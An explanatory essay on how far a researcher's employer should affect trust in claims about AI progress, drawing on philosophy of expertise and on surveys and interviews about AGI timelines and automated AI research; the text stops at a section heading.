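# Weighing expert opinion on AI progress by the institutions researchers belong to

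## What does a researcher's employer tell you about a claim?

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI is improving and what it will never be able to do. Few people outside the field can check their claims, so many readers go by affiliation, the institution that employs or funds a researcher. Some readers treat a forecast from OpenAI as inside knowledge, while others treat it as advertising. They may see a professor's doubt as independent or as out of date. Philosophers call it deference when someone adopts a belief because an expert holds it, without being able to check the reasons, and they have written a good deal about when this is sensible. More recently, surveys and interviews have recorded what AI researchers expect and why.

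*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI will automate AI research. Seven worked at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and most of those seven saw a fairly clear path to automation through incremental improvement. The nine academics were more divided, and several named obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One company scientist thought a model with excellent coding skills would need only a little more work to do machine-learning research at a superhuman level. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. The sample is small and far from random (182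 invitations led to 25 interviews), and opinion did not divide strictly by employer, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

When experts make contradictory claims about AI progress, a listener who has never trained a model cannot settle the dispute by thinking harder, because both sides know far more than the listener does.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

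The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice must judge between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to judge them by. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five things a novice could similarly use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

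A novice can't easily use experts' arguments directly, because she has no way to tell whether many of the premises, which Goldman calls esoteric, are true. She may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, since coached witnesses have that too. None of these judgments depends on who employs the experts.

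It has a large bearing on agreement. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and a second expert, Y, then endorses it. By Goldman's analysis, hearing both of them should multiply the listener's odds on H by

If researchers X and Y both believe a claim H, their beliefs together multiply the odds of H by [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)].

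Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If Y would go along with X just as readily when X is wrong, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's endorsement adds nothing, nor would endorsements from a thousand such followers. Participants in Field and colleagues' study generally said their coworkers thought much as they did. So ten endorsements from one company, or from one circle of sceptical professors, probably provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions.

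Agreement across employers is better evidence. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI at an accelerating rate. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, reports that the warning had 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and a vice-president of Meta. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, so an OpenAI salary does not explain why he signed. But the 22 authors' views are not independent, because co-authors persuade one another before they publish.

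Goldman treats credentials, including work experience, as certificates from other experts. A job at Google DeepMind or Berkeley is such a certificate, because people who know the field thought this person worth hiring. But they vouched for the person's ability to do research, which doesn't by itself show that the person can predict where research will go.

Goldman's commonsense rule about interests is that if exactly one of two experts has a reason to lie, and a novice knows nothing else, she should trust the other one. Interests also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The gap doesn't measure bias alone, since a company that paid only for studies of its most promising drugs would produce a gap too. Goldman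 is more worried about biases that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding. Corroboration from inside the community cannot expose these biases, which are not limited to companies.

Alvin Goldman argues that track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the expert was right. Forecasts about AI can be checked the same way if they are specific enough. But an employer's name is a poor substitute for a researcher's own track record.

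### The genetic fallacy

A researcher's employer may give them a motive for making a claim, but a motive is not enough to make the claim wrong. Rejecting or accepting a claim because of its origin, when the origin has no bearing on its truth, is the genetic fallacy. In March 2025, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were predicting human-level AI within a few years, Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, came close to dismissing the forecast because of who made it. The companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he said in the AFP report *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He may well have been right about the motive.

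The origin of a claim often does bear on whether it is true, and in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* Klement (2002) explains when. If a reliable process produced a belief, such as looking at a cat from two metres away in daylight, it is not fallacious to conclude that the belief is probably true. But an unreliable source is usually not enough to show that a claim is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is still right half of the time. To infer from a claim's origin that it is false, a critic needs a source that is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Concluding that a claim is false because a company made it therefore requires a track record showing that company claims of that kind are usually false.

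A critic can use the origins of an expert's belief to take away a reason for sharing it. One argument holds that people inside the companies expect rapid progress, and that the best explanation is that they have seen evidence of it. Klement points out that such an argument fails if something else better explains their belief. Perhaps they own shares, or perhaps they joined because they already believed it. The same reply works against the argument that obstacles must exist because professors see them. One professor told Field and colleagues that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion there risked being taken for a crackpot. Neither reply shows that the expert's claim is false. The listener goes back to the probability she gave it before the expert spoke, which may be quite low for a surprising claim with an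 early date attached.

How much an expert's employer matters depends on what the expert has offered. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony, where facts about the speaker are relevant, from reasoning, where they are not. A mathematical proof is a clear example. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude, but nobody had yet verified it. The public has only his word and his employer's name to go on until other mathematicians can check the steps, after which neither matters.

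Most claims about AI progress mix testimony and inference. 정 relays Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the code its developers approved in May 2026, and that the share of its research tasks AI carried out with only human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within months. Anyone can examine the inference from those figures to faster progress, but the figures themselves are testimony, so it is fair to ask who measured them.

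### Five kinds of institution

Goldman's juror wanted to know whether the witness was at the scene and whether they had a reason to lie. For researchers, the answers differ between at least five kinds of employer, so dividing them into industry and academia is too coarse.

| Institution | What its researchers can see | Who pays | What it gains from being believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Its own unreleased models, failed experiments and internal tests, but not its rivals' | Investors, customers or a parent company | Capital, sales, recruits and influence over regulation |
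| Corporate research group in a company that does not lead in frontier models (Apple's machine-learning researchers in 2025) | Released models and whatever its own company builds | The company's other business | Scientific standing, and perhaps reassurance for shareholders that the company has not missed much |
| University | Released models, and open models that it can take apart | Public and private grants, tuition, sometimes company money | Publications, grants and the respect of peers |
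| Nonprofit (METR, which measures what AI agents can do) | Released models, and unreleased ones where a developer grants access | Donors and foundations | Donations and influence, which may depend on its problem looking serious |
| Government institute (the UK's AI Security Institute) | Released models, unreleased ones by agreement, and sometimes secret information | Taxpayers | Budget, authority and continued access |

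All five have interests of their own, and some people fit in more than one row. Some professors also work for companies, and some former employees still hold shares.

The last column is also weaker evidence about the direction of the bias than it seems. A frontier developer gains from the belief that its technology is advancing quickly, but the same belief invites regulation. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. That appears to go against the company's commercial interest. Kersting thinks talk of danger is itself a sales pitch, because it presents the companies as the only ones fit to handle the technology. Kersting may be right, but a motive counts against a statement only if it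 makes the company more likely to make that statement than another. A critic who finds a selfish motive behind every statement a company could make can't use motive to tell its honest statements from its dishonest ones.

A university affiliation deserves the same scrutiny. A scientist at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that academics avoid the subject of automated AI research for fear of losing funding. This is only one outsider's impression, but such a fear would be as real a conflict of interest as holding share options.

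### Three explanations for the same gap

The link between affiliation and opinion is weak. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, while Hinton and Bengio were warning of powerful AI from universities. Where a link does exist, it has three main possible explanations, and participants in the 2025 interviews raised all of them.

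An information advantage means that one group has relevant evidence the other lacks. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched the systems improve year after year and the arguments against further progress turn out to be false. A conflict of interest is a financial or reputational stake in what the audience believes. The more sceptical participants noted that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. A selection effect is a difference that arises because people with certain beliefs joined one of the groups. Some company participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the frontier developers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave Barfield the same explanation.

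Selection can bias a field's forecasts even when its members are honest and have no secret information. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that even unbiased forecasters make errors in both directions, so if only the most optimistic of them enter a field, the field will be too optimistic. The page compares predictions made after 2000 of the year by which human-level AI would be more likely than not. The median was 2033 among people who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts describes this gap as of 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, so the fortunes now at stake in frontier developers cannot have caused it.

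An invented survey shows why the explanation matters. Suppose a field consists of 100 company researchers and 100 university researchers, and a pollster asks them all whether AI will do most of an AI researcher's job within five years. Sixty of the company researchers and thirty of the university researchers say yes.

- **Information advantage.** The university researchers would also split 60 to 40 if they saw the company's unreleased results. The reader should lean towards 60%, and press the company to publish.
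- **Conflict of interest.** Everyone has the same evidence, but thirty of the sixty company researchers say yes only because their shares or their standing at work depend on it. The reader should lean towards 30%. (If the bias sits in the university instead, and thirty believers there are keeping quiet to avoid ridicule, she should lean towards 60%.)
- **Selection effect.** Everyone has the same evidence and answers honestly, but of the field's ninety believers, sixty took company jobs because they were believers. The gap is a fact about careers. The reader should ignore it and pool the groups, which gives 90 out of 200, or 45%.

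A poll would give the same results in each of these cases, so it can't show which one is true. People who change jobs can provide some evidence, because someone who leaves a frontier developer keeps the temperament that took them there and most of what they learned, but gives up the salary, though not always the shares. The four former employees in the 2025 interviews had mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. Later releases can also help, since unreleased models or their successors usually come out. If inside information was the reason for a disagreement about what a particular model could do, outsiders should come to agree with insiders once they can test it.

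## Who counts as an expert on AI progress?

A claim about AI progress usually draws on several skills, and few people have all of them. Newspapers obscure this by calling company scientists and professors alike AI experts, which makes a dispute between them look like one between equals. For example, several kinds of knowledge bear on the forecast that AI agents will do most of a software engineer's work by 2030. Someone who builds models can judge whether they still improve with more data and computing power. An evaluator, who measures what models can do, knows how often today's agents finish a day's work without help. A theorist may know of a proof that limits what a certain kind of model can learn. All three may be ignorant of how well the agents handle a bank's thirty-year-old code, which a manager at the bank might know well. Predicting the year also takes skill in forecasting, which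 people learn by making many predictions and checking the results.

An employer's name doesn't reveal which of these skills someone has. OpenAI and Anthropic hire economists as well as engineers, and a professor of computer science may be a theorist who has never trained a large model. A novice who goes by credentials, as Goldman suggests, would also have to ask what the employer hired the person to do.

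### Doing the work and knowing the talk

In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2007) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without that ability. People acquire this fluency through long conversation with practitioners. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he could not have built a detector himself. In one test, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. Of nine specialists who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell which were the sociologist's and two mistook Collins for the physicist.

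People with interactional expertise fall between Goldman's novice and her two experts. A reporter who has talked to model builders for years may recognise an objection that researchers answered long ago, though she has never trained a model. Many AI researchers are in the same position outside their own specialism. A specialist in image recognition may know language models mainly from papers and conversations with colleagues, and may know nothing about electricity supply.

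The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls it epistemic trespassing when experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples in *Epistemic Trespassing* is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne also discusses hybrid questions, which need evidence from several fields. The date of AGI is one, since it depends on chips, power stations, investors and regulators as well as on algorithms. Almost everyone who names a date is therefore trespassing to some degree, as when an engineer makes judgments about economics or an economist about machine learning. Ballantyne mostly advises trespassers to be less confident, which applies to an optimistic engineer at a frontier developer as much as to a sceptical professor.

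### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often can't explain the reasons for a judgment, so a listener has to decide how much to trust their intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the same cues tend to come before the same outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A neonatal nurse's sense that a baby is developing an infection can meet both conditions, whereas a pundit's sense of world politics in twenty years meets neither. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither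 condition holds.

Engineers can develop good judgment about debugging training runs because they get fast, repeated feedback. While a model trains, they watch its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts its training data. The loss should fall fairly smoothly. If it suddenly jumps, the cause may be corrupted data, a faulty chip, or a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) that is too high. An engineer can go back to a saved copy of the model, change one thing, restart, and often see within hours whether that worked. After she has done this a few hundred times, her hunch about an odd-looking curve deserves a lot of weight. It deserves less for the very largest runs, which cost too much for anyone to practise on hundreds of them.

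Predicting when AGI will arrive fails on both counts. Nobody has watched AGI arrive several times and learned which signs come first. A researcher who predicts it for 2042 must wait sixteen years for feedback, which may still be unclear. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% of them thought that AGI already existed. Cybernews had defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. The poll is small and its respondents may be unrepresentative, but it suggests that researchers could look at the same systems in 2042 and still disagree about whether the prediction was right.

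This counts only against intuition, and not against a researcher who argues from a measured trend.

Forecasters get much better feedback on some questions about AI progress than on the date of AGI. One example is when a model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Forecasters who answer many such questions will see their errors within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute treats forecasting as a skill separate from AI research, and polls AI experts separately from superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching the 80% milestone by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, while the public's median was 2037.

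Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is often fractionated, meaning that a professional has skill in some tasks and little in others, and may not notice the difference. An engineer who is nearly always right about training runs could easily feel just as certain about predictions for AI in 2042.

### How surveys choose their experts

A survey of experts needs a sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used four such lists for a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

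| Whom Müller and Bostrom asked | What put people on the list | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Attendance | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | Attendance | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | Membership | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | Citations | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

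Each list favours a different kind of person. People who travel to a conference on AGI probably already think it worth planning for, so selection could explain their earlier date. Ranking by citations favours researchers with decades-old papers, perhaps on methods that newer systems no longer use. Membership of a society shows little more than an interest in its subject. The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, so its answers weighed heavily in the median for all 170 respondents, which was also 2040.

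AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, chooses whom to survey only by whether they published at a leading venue in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 they have also included ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers found email addresses for 92% of the authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The rule is open and mechanical, so the organisers can't fill the list with people they agree with.

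A paper at one of these venues shows that its authors can do publishable research, and the number of people who qualify has grown greatly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at the five conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. It classes 92% of the papers from those years as empirical, so theorists are probably a small minority of the people AI Impacts invites. Specialists in the long-term future of AI are also scarce. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, describes the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

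Questions about harm call for a wider range of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts who rated risks anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a mix of AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, including two people who worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Others gave their affiliation as "Independent". A banker may well know more than a model builder about AI-assisted fraud, but adds little on when models will reach some technical milestone. A headline about "272 experts" therefore describes very different people from one about "2,778 AI authors".

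Most people invited to a survey don't answer, and those who do may think differently from those who don't. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, a reader objected that researchers who were unworried about AI might have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good answer for the extinction question, but there is some sign that nonresponse made the forecast dates later. People with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about eleven years earlier than others, and they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, so a complete response would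 probably have produced an earlier date. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part, which tilts the sample towards junior researchers.

### Two questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey of the series in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance that machines could take over all occupations by 2098. The answers were more than a year and a half old when published, but the 56-year gap between the two dates matters more here than the dates themselves.

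AI Impacts defines HLMI much more demandingly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that meet the same standard. In both cases AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore aspects for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. By any given year, full automation of labour should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI. Yet in every survey of the series, respondents have predicted a later date for full automation of labour than for HLMI.

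| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted herself. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. The organisers assigned the questions at random, and random groups of that size should hold nearly the same views, so something about the questions moved the answers by decades.

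The method of averaging accounts for some of the width of the gap. Each respondent links three years to three probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through those points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. They then average the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. A minority can push this date back a long way. If 40% of respondents see almost no chance before 2200, the other 60% must be about 83% sure, on average, before F(t) reaches 50%. The curves also extend beyond the dates that some respondents considered. Half of them stated probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while the 2023 estimate for all occupations lay 93 years ahead.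 The gap between the milestones is much smaller at 10% probability, which the 2023 respondents gave for HLMI by 2027 and full automation by 2037. So the exact figure of 56 years shouldn't be taken too seriously, but averaging doesn't explain why the dates come in the wrong order.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem further off than the abstract phrase "every task" does. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that some people may not have thought of physical work until they read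 "occupations", or may have taken automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption.

The 2023 survey had another wording effect. AI Impacts asked half of the HLMI respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach a given percentage, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second after 34. Both groups had the same definition of HLMI, so differences in meaning can't explain the gap.

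A researcher with a well-founded estimate would not double it because the questioner had changed which part of the question was left blank. Many respondents probably had no estimate until they took the survey. The date from any such survey could easily be wrong by decades, and the large number of respondents doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise average of improvised guesses.

Comparisons that keep the wording fixed are more trustworthy. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Even the later of the two HLMI answers in 2023 was 34 years away, compared with a combined estimate of 37 years in the previous survey. AI Impacts had added four venues, but researchers who published in them held similar opinions to those from the original two. AI researchers did come to expect faster progress,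 even if neither year's dates are reliable.

### Good at diagnosis, bad at dates

A defender of the researchers can accept all this and reply that it concerns only their ability to forecast. A researcher who works with AI agents every day may see that they lose track of long projects. She gets feedback from each failed run within minutes or hours, so her judgment of this weakness comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. She may still not know when someone will fix it, because that depends on other people's budgets and on ideas that nobody has had yet.

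The surveys modestly support this reply. AI Impacts also asks about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved by 13. Forecasts for these tasks were steadier, but they could still be wrong, and most of the dates were less than a decade away, so they could not move much earlier.

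Someone can think that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would take such a breakthrough, yet 66% said it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. Some of them may have been confused, but others may have thought the breakthrough was close. The academics who told Field and colleagues that a breakthrough was necessary may be right, but agreeing with them is not in itself a reason to think the breakthrough is decades away.

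When a researcher claims that a kind of AI system cannot do something or will stop improving at it, it matters whether the claim is a diagnosis or a forecast. "Today's models can't do this" is a diagnosis that others can test right away. The researcher's skill in testing models provides much less support for "Language models will never do this", which is a forecast with no date. Researchers often make both claims in the same paragraph, so readers have to separate them.

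### Researchers whom surveys miss

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that its latest survey probably under-represents staff at frontier developers. These companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where the survey finds its names. An engineer who spent 2023 training an unreleased model and wrote no papers wasn't on the list, so no reminder or payment could have brought her into the survey. The same goes for an evaluator at a government institute who writes reports for its website instead of conference papers.

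Suppose that 2,000 researchers work at frontier developers and 10,000 work elsewhere, and that a tenth of the frontier researchers and half of the others publish at a leading venue in a given year. A survey that samples from those who published would have 200 frontier researchers and 5,000 others in its sampling frame, so the frontier share would drop from one in six to one in 26. If frontier researchers give HLMI by 2040 a 70% chance on average and the others give it 40%, the average for the whole field is 45%, but the survey average would be 41%.

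A 10% response rate among frontier staff would barely affect the overall average, but only about 20 of them would answer, which is too few to show reliably what frontier staff in particular believe. Those 20 would also be people whose employers let them publish, and they may work on less secret projects. Giving their answers extra weight would correct the share of frontier staff in the results, but it wouldn't show what colleagues missing from the survey think. Field and colleagues avoided this problem by approaching people individually, though on a much smaller scale.

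A company's publication policy can therefore change what "AI researchers" appear to believe even if no one changes their mind. If frontier staff expect HLMI sooner than others do, the survey's date should have become later as they gradually disappeared from the sampling frame. It became earlier instead, moving from 2047 to 2042, so this bias can't have caused the change and may have hidden part of it.

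Adding the missing people would not fix a harder problem, which is that a survey average counts every respondent equally. This is the wrong way to combine their opinions if some of them have information the others lack.

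## Do industry and academic researchers disagree?

Company researchers' answers need separate treatment only if they differ from everyone else's. In 2025 interviews, academics and staff at frontier developers differed on whether AI will automate AI research. Larger surveys have found little or no difference between industry and academia, but they asked about other things and grouped frontier developers with all other companies.

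### What the interviews found

Most participants from frontier AI companies told Field and colleagues that the path to automated AI research was clear, while academics were more divided. Most of the five participants from other companies and nonprofits expected major obstacles.

The company scientists had spent more time on the question. All seven said that colleagues regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, and one was impressed that the company's leaders brought up the dangers unprompted. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Company staff have therefore probably heard more of the objections and replies. But they also work among people who mostly agree with them, which can lead them to mistake a guess for common knowledge.

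Academic caution is older than today's AI companies. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes several "winters", slumps that followed overpromising. Many machine-learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence", and the field learned not to speculate about the future. Peer review helps to maintain this caution. One professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise look as if they don't know enough. The caution comes from experience of failed predictions, but it would lead academics to doubt a correct prediction as readily as a false one. Frontier developers answer to investors instead of reviewers, which pushes them towards optimism.

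The disagreement is narrower than the phrases "clear path" and "major obstacles" suggest. Field and colleagues told participants that they meant AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is a much lower bar than replacing researchers. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and both optimists and sceptics often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The PhD student who doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas still expected AI, within a year or two, to find much more efficient ways to pre-train models, the first and usually most expensive stage of building one. A scientist at a frontier developer thought automation was already happening gradually, and rejected the idea that it would suddenly start working one day. A sceptic like the student and an optimist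 like the scientist could make nearly the same prediction for 2027.

The optimists did not always rely on inside knowledge either. One company scientist planned around METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, which are public and equally available to academics. METR defines a task's length as the time a human would need. The scientist assumed that this length doubles every four months and that perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, so agents would be able to do a week's work in about 20 months.

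The choice of participants may have biased this comparison in either direction. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through contacts and recommendations. The academics had probably thought more about automated research than most professors, so the interviews may understate the gap between a typical professor and a typical company scientist. But company scientists who agree to an interview on this subject may be unusually convinced that it matters, which would exaggerate the gap.

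Geography may also explain some of the difference between industry and academic researchers. A professor in China reported that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If most of the staff at frontier AI companies worked in California and the academics were more spread out, some of the apparent difference between employers is due to location.

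Field and colleagues also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the transcripts into the categories they compared. The study included only seven company scientists, so moving two of them to another category would noticeably change the result.

### A gap of three percentage points

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences in a far larger sample. In June and July 2024, the team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government.

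One survey asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the answers were sorted into about fifty topics. Hype came up in 7% of answers from company researchers and 4% from others, while jobs came up in 9% and 7%. Among industry researchers, 43% said AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work, compared with 47% of academics.

Company researchers agreed more often than academics that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as a critic of industry would expect. But they were also more worried about hype, even though their employers supposedly profit from exaggeration. Perhaps this is because they see the marketing up close, or because they fear the disappointment that follows. The hype difference is very unlikely to be a fluke (p = 0.00002, meaning that if the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would turn up about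 twice in 100,000 surveys). It is still small, because over 90% of both groups gave other answers.

Researchers' views differed more by their beliefs about AGI than by their employer. Among researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Overall, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues don't break that answer down by employer in the paper, though that breakdown would have been the closest comparison with the interviews.

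The two studies need not conflict. Someone can expect AI to automate AI research by 2028 and still worry most about misinformation, so similar worries don't imply similar forecasts. More than a year also passed between the survey and the interviews, and AI agents improved a lot in that time.

How a survey defines "industry" matters even more. Suppose a tenth of the company researchers in a survey work at frontier developers, and 80% of those frontier researchers expect automated AI research soon, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 44% of all company researchers expect it, compared with 40% of academics. The survey would show a gap of only 4 percentage points between industry and academia, even though the gap between frontier researchers and everyone else is 40 points.

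### Whose doubts does the 76% measure?

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI ran for its 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented this as the view of AI researchers in general. But the survey had only 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% corporate researchers, and the question covered all current approaches, not just language models.

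AAAI reports totals for all respondents, not separate results for companies and universities. If the people who answered this question had the same mix of employers as the whole sample, a large majority of those outside corporate research must have been doubtful: (76 − 19) / 81, or 70%, if every corporate researcher shared the doubt, and 76 / 81, or 94%, if none did. The corporate researchers could have been unanimous either way.

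Even that assumption is doubtful, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people.

The respondents' research traditions may matter more than their employers. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Anyone who believes this will doubt that larger neural networks are enough. They may be right, but a sample from another part of the field could give a very different result. The 18-year gap in the predictions that AI Impacts collected was also between specialisms, not employers.

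### Comparing professions directly

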